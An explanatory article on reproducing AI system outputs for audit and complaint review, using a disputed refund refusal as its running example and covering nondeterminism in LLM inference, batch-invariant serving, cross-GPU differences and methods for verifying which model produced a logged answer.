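# Reproducibility of AI Systems and Its Role in Review, Audit and After-the-Fact Investigation

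## What it means to reproduce what an AI system did

An AI system is reproducible if someone can repeat what it did and get the same result. The idea comes from experimental science, where researchers repeat one another's work to check whether a finding holds. In AI, reproducibility also helps reviewers investigate disputed results. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer customers, sort applications and operate other software. When someone challenges a result, a reviewer has to establish what ran and, where possible, run it again.

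In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) complain of "prevalent confusion over validation terminology". Much of that confusion is about what has to match, and how closely, before a repetition counts as a success.

### A disputed refund

Suppose that a customer of an online shop asked its support assistant last month for a refund on a late parcel. The assistant is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words, and it turned the request down. The customer now disputes the refusal, and the shop's complaints officer wants to run the request again. The officer would need:

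- the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, in the version that was live that day
- the surrounding code, which assembles the model's input, interprets its output and carries out the chosen action
- the settings, such as how much randomness the shop allowed in the choice of words
- the full prompt, which includes the shop's hidden instructions and the earlier conversation as well as the customer's message
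- the random seed, a starting number for the computer's random choices
- the documents the assistant retrieved, here the refund policy as it stood that day
- the responses of its tools, such as the order database's entry for the parcel
- the hardware, and the low-level software running on it.

Most of these can change within a month for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer. The database entry, for example, may have changed from "in transit" to "delivered". In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund dispute as its running example, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the causes of variation by the layer at which they enter, from the choice of a single word to live data and business processes. A seed controls only the first of those layers and cannot keep a webpage or database row from changing. If the officer only retypes the customer's message, the model receives a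 different input from last month's, so a different answer would prove nothing about the first one.

### How the assistant arrived at its answer

The refusal resulted from both training and inference. Training sets a model's weights from data, and the developer finished it before the shop put the assistant to work. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. The refusal happened during inference, which didn't change the weights. A reviewer starts with inference to find out why the assistant refused this customer, but has to go back to training to find out how the model came to have a tendency to refuse.

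A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Separate software, called the decoder, turns the logits into probabilities and picks one token, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

Hydari and Iqbal describe a toy version in which the assistant has four possible next tokens, each representing an action. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case to a person, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of token *i* is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all four tokens, where *z* is the logit and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

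| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the highest-scoring token, which here means the assistant looks up the order every time. At temperature 1 the assistant denies the request outright in about 2 runs out of 100. If the complaints officer reruns the request ten times at that setting, there is about an 82% chance that none of the runs will produce a denial, so the officer would learn very little from such a result about whether the assistant denied the original request.

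The random choice can usually be repeated, because computers normally draw from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose whole sequence of numbers is determined by the seed. Each draw is a number between 0 and 1, and the decoder divides that interval among the candidates in proportion to their probabilities. In the toy case at temperature 1, the lookup is assigned the range from 0 to 0.637 and the denial the range from 0.981 to 1. A draw of 0.99 therefore selects the denial, and will select it again as long as the probabilities are the same.

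Hydari and Iqbal extend this to whole answers by induction. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights, input, decoding code and generator state. If equal inputs give equal logits, both copies compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and pick the same token. Their inputs are then still equal, so the next token matches too, and so does every token after it. The tutorial includes code to demonstrate this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small and old open model, each sampling 40 tokens from the same seed. So sampling alone does not make an answer unrepeatable. The weakest premise is that equal inputs give equal logits, since rounding in the arithmetic can differ slightly with the load on a shared server.

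In an agent, a small difference between runs can also grow. If one run produces the token for a lookup and another produces the token for escalation, the runs call different tools, receive different responses and feed those responses into their next prompts. After a few rounds, one run may end in a refund and the other with the customer in a queue.

### Four grades of sameness

The strictest grade is bitwise reproduction, in which a repeated computation gives a result identical in every bit. In the refund case, every logit at every step must match to the last stored digit. If a logit of 1.35 comes back as 1.3500001, the repetition has failed at this grade, even though no customer could notice the difference.

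Reproducing the same text is a less strict requirement than reproducing the same computation. The logits can differ in the seventh digit as long as the decoder picks the same tokens. Such small differences usually don't affect the text, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, they can reverse their order, and everything after that point may change. Matching text is therefore good evidence of what the system did, but weaker evidence that the underlying computation was the same.

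Statistical reproduction means that repeated runs show the same behaviour at the same rate, within a stated margin, even though individual runs differ. Say the shop's tests before launch produced 19 denials in 1,000 runs of one request, and an outside tester later gets 23 in 1,000. With a margin of one percentage point, the tester has reproduced the behaviour. The tester has not reproduced this particular customer's denial, and the result cannot establish that the customer received one.

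At the fourth grade, an independent reviewer reaches the same conclusion. The shop's own staff may have concluded that the refusal broke the refund policy because the assistant had retrieved an outdated version of it. An outsider then reaches that conclusion from the same documentation, perhaps by another method. *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, Gundersen's essay for the OECD, defines reproducibility in much the same way, as independent researchers drawing the same conclusions from an experiment using the documentation that the original researchers shared. Gundersen counts doing the same thing again only as repeatability.

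Gundersen also divides reproduction by degree, using the example of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. A study is outcome reproducible if every picture gets the same label as before. It is analysis reproducible if some labels change but the same statistical test still supports the same conclusion, such as that one algorithm beats another. It is inferentially reproducible if a different test also supports that conclusion. Gundersen ranks outcome reproducibility lowest and inferential reproducibility highest, the reverse of what an engineer might expect. Identical output from the same code and data shows only that the result carries over to another computer, whereas a conclusion that holds with new data and a new analysis deserves more trust.

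Gundersen's ranking suits science, where the question is whether a general claim holds, but a complaint concerns one event. The customer is owed an account of last month's refusal, and an exact repetition helps in a way the ranking leaves out, by linking the reconstruction to what actually happened. It does not settle whether the refusal was right, which is a matter for judgment at the fourth grade.

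### Reliability, accuracy and other neighbours

Policy documents mention several other properties alongside reproducibility, and a system can have one without another. The glossary of the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment questionnaire from an expert group advising the European Commission, is a convenient source of definitions.

By that glossary's definition, a system is reliable if it behaves as expected even on inputs it wasn't trained or tested on. An assistant running at temperature zero on frozen software might mishandle every request written in Portuguese, identically each time, which would make it reproducible but unreliable. Another assistant might word each answer differently and still apply the refund policy correctly to everyone.

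Accuracy is, informally, the fraction of predictions that a model gets right. If the shop's hidden instructions give a refund window of 14 days when the policy allows 30, the assistant can be reproducibly wrong, giving the same customer the same mistaken refusal on every run. This kind of error is easier to investigate than one that appears only on some runs, because investigators can repeat it while they look for its cause.

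Traceability means being able to find out which data and which model or rules led to a decision. If the shop logged all of this but its supplier withdrew the model two weeks later, the officer can trace the refusal in detail but cannot rerun the decision.

Explainability differs even more from reproducibility. The *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, a checklist from Singapore, defines it as the ability to assess the factors behind a system's decision and its overall behaviour. Reproducing a large neural network's refusal a thousand times, bit for bit, does not show what led to it. The two are still linked in practice. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, guidance from a European research project, warns that a result may be less explainable if nobody can reproduce it. In the refund case, an officer who can rerun the request can also change one thing at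 a time, such as the delivery date or the policy text, and see when the refusal becomes a refund.

Auditability depends on people and access as much as on software. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines a system as auditable if it and the processes around it can be evaluated systematically and independently against standards set beforehand, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. If the shop can repeat any run in its own offices but lets no outsider see the logs, its assistant is reproducible but not auditable. The paper cites earlier work that lists reproducibility among the things that enhance auditability. Reproducibility therefore helps an audit, but this leaves open whether a review can be done without it.

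### Who reviews, and when

The first people to review an AI system usually work for its developer or for the company using it. They are the least credible reviewers, even though they have the best access to the system. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the results.

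Outside reviewers include audit firms, researchers, civil society groups and journalists. Verma and colleagues give the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Regulators are another group. Under the EU's AI Act, member states designate independent organisations, called "notified bodies", to assess whether certain high-risk systems meet the law's requirements. Courts come last in most disputes, and they depend heavily on what the parties or their experts can establish about a system that may have been changed or withdrawn since it caused the trouble.

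The timing of a review affects what is needed to reproduce a run. In a planned review, such as an assessment before a product goes on sale, the reviewer picks the test inputs, can fix the seed and software in advance, and can replace live databases with recorded copies. If any records are missing, the reviewer can run the test again. An after-the-fact review begins because of a complaint, an incident or a legal demand, and examines a run that nobody chose in advance to study. The reviewer has only the records the system stored at the time and can't collect missing ones later.

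Hydari and Iqbal recommend running the system with a fixed seed before release, which helps engineers tell whether a change in behaviour came from the prompt, the tools, the code or a new model version. They also recommend seeded runs after an incident, when these can "help replay or approximate a problematic trajectory" if someone logged the original context, tool responses and settings.

### How reproducibility entered AI guidance

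In the 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the European Commission's appointed High-Level Expert Group on AI placed reproducibility under technical robustness and safety, one of seven requirements. The group described it as whether an AI experiment exhibits the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. In its assessment list of July 2020, the group used a looser definition, the "closeness between the results of two actions" given the same input and method, and set no threshold for how close the results must be. The group also asked organisations in the list whether they have tested which conditions affect reproducibility, and whether they keep logs or other documentation to check it.

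Singapore included reproducibility in AI Verify, a voluntary scheme that two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched in May 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* explains that companies assess their own systems, and that at that stage they assessed reproducibility through documents, such as records of where a model and its data came from, with no technical test. A revised version, released in May 2025, covers generative AI as well, which produces text or images, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

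AI Verify's 2025 definition has two parts. The first, that a system should consistently perform its required functions under stated conditions for a specific period, describes reliability. The second is the ability "for an independent party to produce the same results given similar inputs". The European expert group instead held the input fixed and only required the results to be close. Unlike the European glossary, AI Verify also gives a reason directly relevant to investigators, which is that reproducing an outcome or an error is "key to identifying and isolating the root cause".

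The scheme's practical check has loosened. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* preserves an earlier version, in which the check was whether a model "produces the same output based on the same input". The 2025 text uses the word "consistent" instead and requires the company to run the model several times and check that the output falls within limits the system's owner accepts. Most chatbots that sample their words would have failed the older test, which probably explains the change. Under the 2025 version, the shop in the refund case would decide how much its assistant may vary. If its limits counted a refusal in 2 runs out of 100 as consistent, the assistant could pass the check and the customer would still have no answer about the refusal.

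## Why the same prompt can give different answers, and how to prevent it

Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness from a language model's answers. Answers can still differ because the logits can change slightly from run to run. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that responses at temperature zero changed when they altered only the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together), the number of GPUs (the graphics processors on which most large models run) or the GPU version.

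On a shared server, batching can also change the output when the seed is fixed, because the standard routine for random choices in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gives results that depend on the other requests in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a replacement in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The replacement computes random numbers from each request's own seed, so the same logits and seed always give the same token. Rounding can still change the logits, and therefore the token.

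### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, illustrate the effect with a format that has room for three digits. In that format 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact answer, 1,253.4, doesn't fit. No later step can recover the lost 3.4, so the order of the additions matters. An ordinary computer gives these results, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

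- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the format has too few digits to hold both 1e20 and the extra 0.1, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning how the terms are grouped can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

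A GPU changes the grouping when it divides a sum among its cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. One core adds them from left to right, while two cores compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* separately and then add the results. Suppose the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the format keeps three significant digits. The single core gets 1,000, because adding a 4 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000 each time. The two cores get 1,000 and 8, which add up to 1,008 and round to 1,010. A language model computes many sums with thousands of terms for every token it generates.

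### How a small difference changes the text

Suppose the refund assistant runs at temperature zero and its two leading candidates are almost tied, with logits of 2.51 for looking up the order and 2.49 for escalating the case. On another run, the additions happen in a different order and the logits come out as 2.49 and 2.50. The decoder now picks escalation, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. Fixing the seed at a higher temperature does not rule this out, because a random draw very close to the boundary between two tokens can select the other one when the probabilities shift.

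Near-ties are uncommon at any one token but likely somewhere in a long answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in generated text. The median gap was large, between 4 and 19 depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, or about three in a 300-token answer.

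Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests a second. The two answers to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and a few pairs matched for all 512. But after the first differing token, most pairs hardly matched again.

### Why the load on the server matters

Many engineers used to blame concurrency when the same prompt gave different answers. A GPU runs many calculations at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which calculations finish first. In a blog entry about the Thinking Machines post, software developer Simon Willison (2025) admitted that he had believed this explanation.

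Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results, even though the GPU ran calculations concurrently and used floating-point numbers. In the kernels that compute a model's logits, cores rarely add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Instead, either one core computes the whole sum, or several cores compute parts of it and the kernel combines them in a fixed order. Repeating exactly the same batch therefore gives exactly the same logits.

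On a real server the batch does not stay the same, and the post traces the variation to this:

1. The server groups requests that are active at the same time, because a GPU handles many together far more efficiently than one by one.
2. The size of the group rises and falls with traffic, and requests can join or leave it between one token and the next.
3. The software picks a kernel, and a way of dividing the work, to suit the size of the batch. With few requests it may split each long sum among several cores to keep them busy. With many, it can give each core whole sums.
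4. The new division changes the order of the additions within the customer's own request, and therefore the rounding.
5. The logits change slightly, and at a near-tie the decoder picks a different token.

Other customers' requests affect only the size and shape of the calculation, and their wording doesn't enter the answer. The server would produce exactly the same output if it received the same requests at the same moments, but each customer controls only their own request. Servers running on ordinary processors have this problem as well as those running on GPUs. To rerun a customer's prompt exactly on such a server, the complaints officer would also need last month's traffic.

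To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company repeated the test with kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

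The differences can also affect whether an answer is right or wrong. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) reports that changing only the load on SGLang changed its answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems (2.5%) in GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics.

### Making the kernels batch-invariant

Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. To achieve it in a typical language model, engineers need to deal with only three operations, the ones that add up long lists of numbers.

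Normalisation rescales each token's internal numbers using the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant version always computes a token's whole sum on one core. Each core works through several tokens in turn when the batch is large, and some cores sit idle when it is small. Thinking Machines Lab considers the idle cores tolerable because small batches finish quickly anyway.

Matrix multiplication takes much more computing time. Each number in the result is a sum of products, and fast libraries divide the work differently for different batch sizes. They may also split a single sum between cores, or use different chip instructions. The simplest remedy is to compile one configuration and use it for every batch size. In the company's tests, this ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, and the slowdown was larger for very small batches.

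Attention, the operation through which a token draws on the tokens before it, is the hardest of the three. It computes sums over the whole conversation, which often have to be split between cores to run fast enough. The usual method calculates how many pieces it needs and divides the conversation evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 the next. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, a conversation of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

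The scheduler can still make answers vary if it cuts a long prompt in the wrong place. LMSYS describes two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time. The ordinary scheduler takes all of the first prompt and fills the remaining space with 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of one customer's prompt determines where the other's is cut. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of the piece size, so here it cuts the second prompt at 2,048 tokens.

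### What it costs in speed

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The answers took 26 seconds with the default version of vLLM, another open-source serving program, and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 61.5% longer than the default. Later that month, LMSYS reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang by an average of 34.35% with two attention libraries, with slowdowns ranging from 24.4% to 46.0% across tests. In every test of 50 trials, deterministic mode gave the same output each time, while normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs. LMSYS still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

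Other tests found larger slowdowns. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels increased the time for one generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds with 32 requests in the batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Because all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels, total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. The slowdown depends heavily on the model, the hardware and the load, so a company can learn little about its own slowdown from a single percentage measured in one test.

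Two designs from 2026 avoid much of the slowdown. CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps most of the fast kernels and holds the shape of the calculation constant by processing each prompt alone, then generating the answers in a batch padded with dummy entries to a fixed size. With CoRun, the same generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, and total output was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the variation comes from how the serving software chooses among them. Their design, Detent, fixes the few values that choice depends on. On two models running on four GPUs, they measured 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang.

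These results make cost a weaker objection than it was in 2025. But a company still has to switch determinism on before anything goes wrong. The feature is optional in both programs, and vLLM's manual page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes it as beta. If the shop ran the normal mode last month and switches to the deterministic one after the complaint, its reruns will all match each other but may differ from the answer the customer received, because different kernels produced that answer.

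### Verifying only the requests that need it

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 for companies that need repeatability for only some requests, such as those in audits or regression tests. The server generates tokens in the normal fast way. For each request marked as deterministic, it then runs the same model again over a fixed number of recent tokens. This second pass always has the same shape, so the order of its additions doesn't vary with traffic.

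If the two passes agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the mismatch, takes the next token from the second pass, discards the rest and resumes generation from there. The server also replaces the intermediate results it had stored for the tokens it keeps, since small errors in them could change later tokens even when the text so far matches.

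Checking a longer stretch of tokens at once makes better use of the GPU but wastes more work when there is a mismatch. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the server had to regenerate 6.81% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46.41% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. In the trial with one deterministic request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens a second, compared with the normal 931.

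LLM-42 guarantees the same tokens under different loads, provided that the GPU type and software stay the same and the kernels in the second pass give a token the same result at every position in a batch of fixed size. Requests are deterministic only if someone marks them beforehand, which is a more practical limitation for complaints. The shop can't know which refusals customers will dispute, so it would have to mark every refund request, or at least every one that could end in a refusal.

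### Specifying and verifying the whole serving engine

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split the same prompt into different chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request. In *Vosti* (2026), Qin, Du and colleagues define determinism for the whole serving engine. If two requests have the same prompt, starting random state, model and configuration, their logits and tokens must match bit for bit at every position that both runs reach, whatever else the server is doing.

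Qin and colleagues compared complete sets of logits under four kinds of variation. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison when they used the FlashAttention 3 (FA3) attention library, but SGLang failed some when it used the Triton library. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, all of these setups failed some comparisons under each kind of variation. The table gives the number of matching logit sets for Gemma.

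| Serving engine | Different batches | Different prompt chunks | Same token read in a prompt or generated | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (Triton) | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
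| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

One cause is that parts of Gemma's attention cover only a limited window of preceding text. FA3 uses the length of the longest conversation in the batch to determine whether it needs to enforce that window, and the result also changes how it divides the work. Qin and colleagues caution that such mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, and a difference in the logits often leaves the text unchanged. But an organisation that has promised bitwise reproduction would need to test its own model, since Llama passed and Gemma did not.

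Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition, selects its kernels at startup and never changes them in response to traffic. Its guarantee rests on a computer-checked proof in two parts. One part shows by induction that scheduling and storage never change the input to a calculation. If every stored result equals what a fresh calculation would give, the same is true after the next step. The other shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order on that input. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

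The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler, the GPU and the translation between the two parts work correctly. It also assumes that certain values in attention are finite, which the engine doesn't check while running. It covers only one GPU and one fixed configuration. It doesn't show that the answers are correct, since an engine that always returned zeros would also satisfy the definition. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and the normal modes of both programs.

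### The same answer on another GPU

The discussion so far applies to reruns on the same type of GPU. Different GPU generations can add numbers in different orders, and their tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices quickly, round in ways that NVIDIA doesn't document. Cooper and colleagues ran three small open models at temperature zero on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems.

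Yuan and colleagues' earlier remedy, LayerCast, does the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This makes the rounding differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them, because each GPU still adds in its own order. In the measurements of near-ties, the share of tokens at risk shrinks in proportion to the size of the rounding differences when gaps are small. Ten times the precision therefore gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that none will change.

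Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition. It avoids tensor cores and uses ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, whose results the IEEE 754 standard specifies to the last bit. It divides each sum based only on the shape of the matrices. It also switches off autotuning, in which software tries several configurations and keeps the fastest. In their tests, autotuning picked the same configuration on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes.

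With ReproFuse, the matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, gave identical bits on all three GPUs in every test. The text also matched in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem diverged at a single tied token, which the researchers traced to the attention kernel on the H100. ReproFuse does not control attention, normalisation or sampling, so it guarantees reproducibility only for the linear layers. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is also slow, and the comparison did not include normal serving.

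The same experiments showed that repeating an old run on a different date can change the prompt. The template for one of the models, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date into the hidden instructions. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the output for up to 37.6% of the prompts. The differences looked just like a hardware problem until the researchers held the date constant.

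Eigen Labs instead requires the same GPU type. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that fixes the GPU model, driver and software package for each request. The team compared hashes, short fingerprints of the data, covering the prompt, logits and tokens. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. The company's matrix kernels ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's library. The reported tests varied the machine and the number of GPUs but not the server load, so they are weaker evidence about busy periods than the Thinking Machines experiment.

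EigenAI uses this repeatability to settle disputes. The model's operator publishes an encrypted copy of each request and answer, with a signed receipt that includes their hashes. If someone challenges an answer within a set period, a committee reruns the request inside protected hardware and compares the bytes. If they differ, the operator loses a deposit. The scheme assumes that the protected hardware is secure, that the published data stays available and that honest members hold at least two thirds of the committee's deposits. It also assumes that the equipment works, since a memory fault could make an honest operator's answer fail the comparison. During testing the company found that faulty memory had changed some results, and it now requires error-correcting memory.

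### Mixture-of-experts models, stored results and draft models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the calculation far more than the rounding difference alone would. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by keeping the router's scores identical. In September 2025, LMSYS could not yet offer deterministic inference for these models in SGLang, but support has since improved. vLLM now lists DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among its validated models, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes a configuration for a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.

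Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert can accept from a batch. Qin and colleagues point out that what happens to one customer's token can then depend on other customers' tokens. Fixing the order of addition doesn't solve this, because the request undergoes a different calculation. Detent's guarantee excludes these models by assuming that each output depends mathematically only on its own input, and Vosti doesn't support any mixture-of-experts models.

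Caching can change the output of ordinary models too. Servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when another request begins with the same words. Requests to the shop's assistant all begin with the same hidden instructions. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones, which a kernel processes in blocks of 32. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, whereas all 128 together fill exactly four. It therefore groups the numbers differently when adding them, even though the text is the same. Placing the new results alongside the stored ones before adding anything prevents this.

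SGLang's deterministic mode supports this kind of reuse with FA3 and Triton but not with a third library, FlashInfer. But support doesn't guarantee identical bits. In the Vosti tests on Llama, the Triton version matched in 13 of 14 comparisons with reused results. Unless an engine matches in every such comparison, a reviewer who wants a bitwise match may need to know what the cache held when the customer's request arrived.

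In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This should change only the speed, but the large model now processes several tokens at a time instead of one, which can change the order of its additions. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 examined a vLLM test that requires the same text with and without a draft model at temperature zero. Even with batch invariance on, the test failed intermittently on one type of GPU, the L4, but passed on others. *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, a list of planned work for vLLM, includes support for speculative decoding with the comment "this might be hard". A company that needs exact reruns would be safer leaving speculative decoding off, though its answers would be slower.

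### When the hardware is gone

A company may have replaced its GPUs by the time a dispute reaches court. Even with a perfect record, repeating an A100 run on an H100 won't produce the same logits, as EigenAI's tests showed. ReproFuse reduces the differences between GPUs, but only if the company was already using it for the original run. Nobody has yet confirmed that its results hold on chips from other manufacturers.

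If the original run used standard kernels, the company can keep a few of the old machines working or rent the same type elsewhere. Otherwise, it can use checks that tolerate small numerical differences. Another option is to emulate the old hardware. Cooper and colleagues describe Hawkeye, a 2026 system whose developers worked out how the tensor cores in three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round their results and reproduced that arithmetic on ordinary processors. Hawkeye runs about ten times slower, which would be far too slow for serving customers but may be acceptable for rerunning one disputed answer.

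## How to check an output that cannot be repeated exactly

Suppose that the shop in the refund case rents its language model from an outside provider. The complaints officer has the provider's log, which contains the prompt, the refusal, the settings and the name of a model. The provider wrote this log, so the officer has only the provider's word that the named model produced the refusal. Even if the log is accurate, a rerun may give different text because of rounding. The officer therefore has to ask the narrower question of whether the named model, with the logged settings, produced this refusal from this prompt.

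Providers sometimes run something other than what they declare. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some providers' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in their tool use. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A reviewer who didn't know about such a fault would look for the cause of a bad answer in the wrong place.

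A provider might advertise a model with 16-bit weights but silently serve a copy with 4-bit weights. This compression, called quantization, limits each weight to 16 values instead of 65,536 and cuts the memory needed to about a quarter, which makes the model cheaper to run. The swap is harder to notice because the copy's answers usually read much like the original's. The officer could expose it by rerunning the model with some tolerance for rounding, imitating the original chip exactly, asking for a cryptographic proof, or relying on a signed statement from the hardware.

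### Comparing tokens when the seed is known

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, needs the log, the random seed and a trusted copy of the declared model. It works as follows:

1. The reviewer feeds the prompt and the whole logged answer to the trusted copy in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer.
2. The reviewer uses the seed to recreate the random numbers behind each choice of token.
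3. At each position, the reviewer compares the token that the trusted copy would have picked with the token in the log, and records how far apart their scores are.
4. The reviewer averages these gaps and checks whether the average is larger than rounding alone produces in honest runs.

The trusted copy always continues from the logged text, so an early mismatch can't disrupt the rest of the comparison the way it would in an ordinary rerun.

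The scores in step 3 come from how most serving software picks a token at random. It adds a random number *gᵢ*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each logit *zᵢ* and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the probability in the usual formula. With the toy refund logits at temperature 1, suppose the seed gives 0.10 for looking up the order, 1.24 for escalating, 0.50 for asking to clarify and 0.30 for denying. The totals are then 2.60, 2.59, 1.50 and −0.70. Rounding could explain a logged escalation, where the gap from the highest total is 0.01, but not a logged denial, where the gap is 3.30.

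Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. But a slightly altered model often matches on more than 95% of tokens, so the reviewer needs many tokens to detect the change. With 300 output tokens, the method separated 4-bit from 16-bit weights with a score above 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers scored detection at thresholds that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches.

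The refusal may be shorter than that. The officer could pool it with other answers from the same provider on the same day, but the result would show how the provider was generally running its model. The refusal might still have been an exception.

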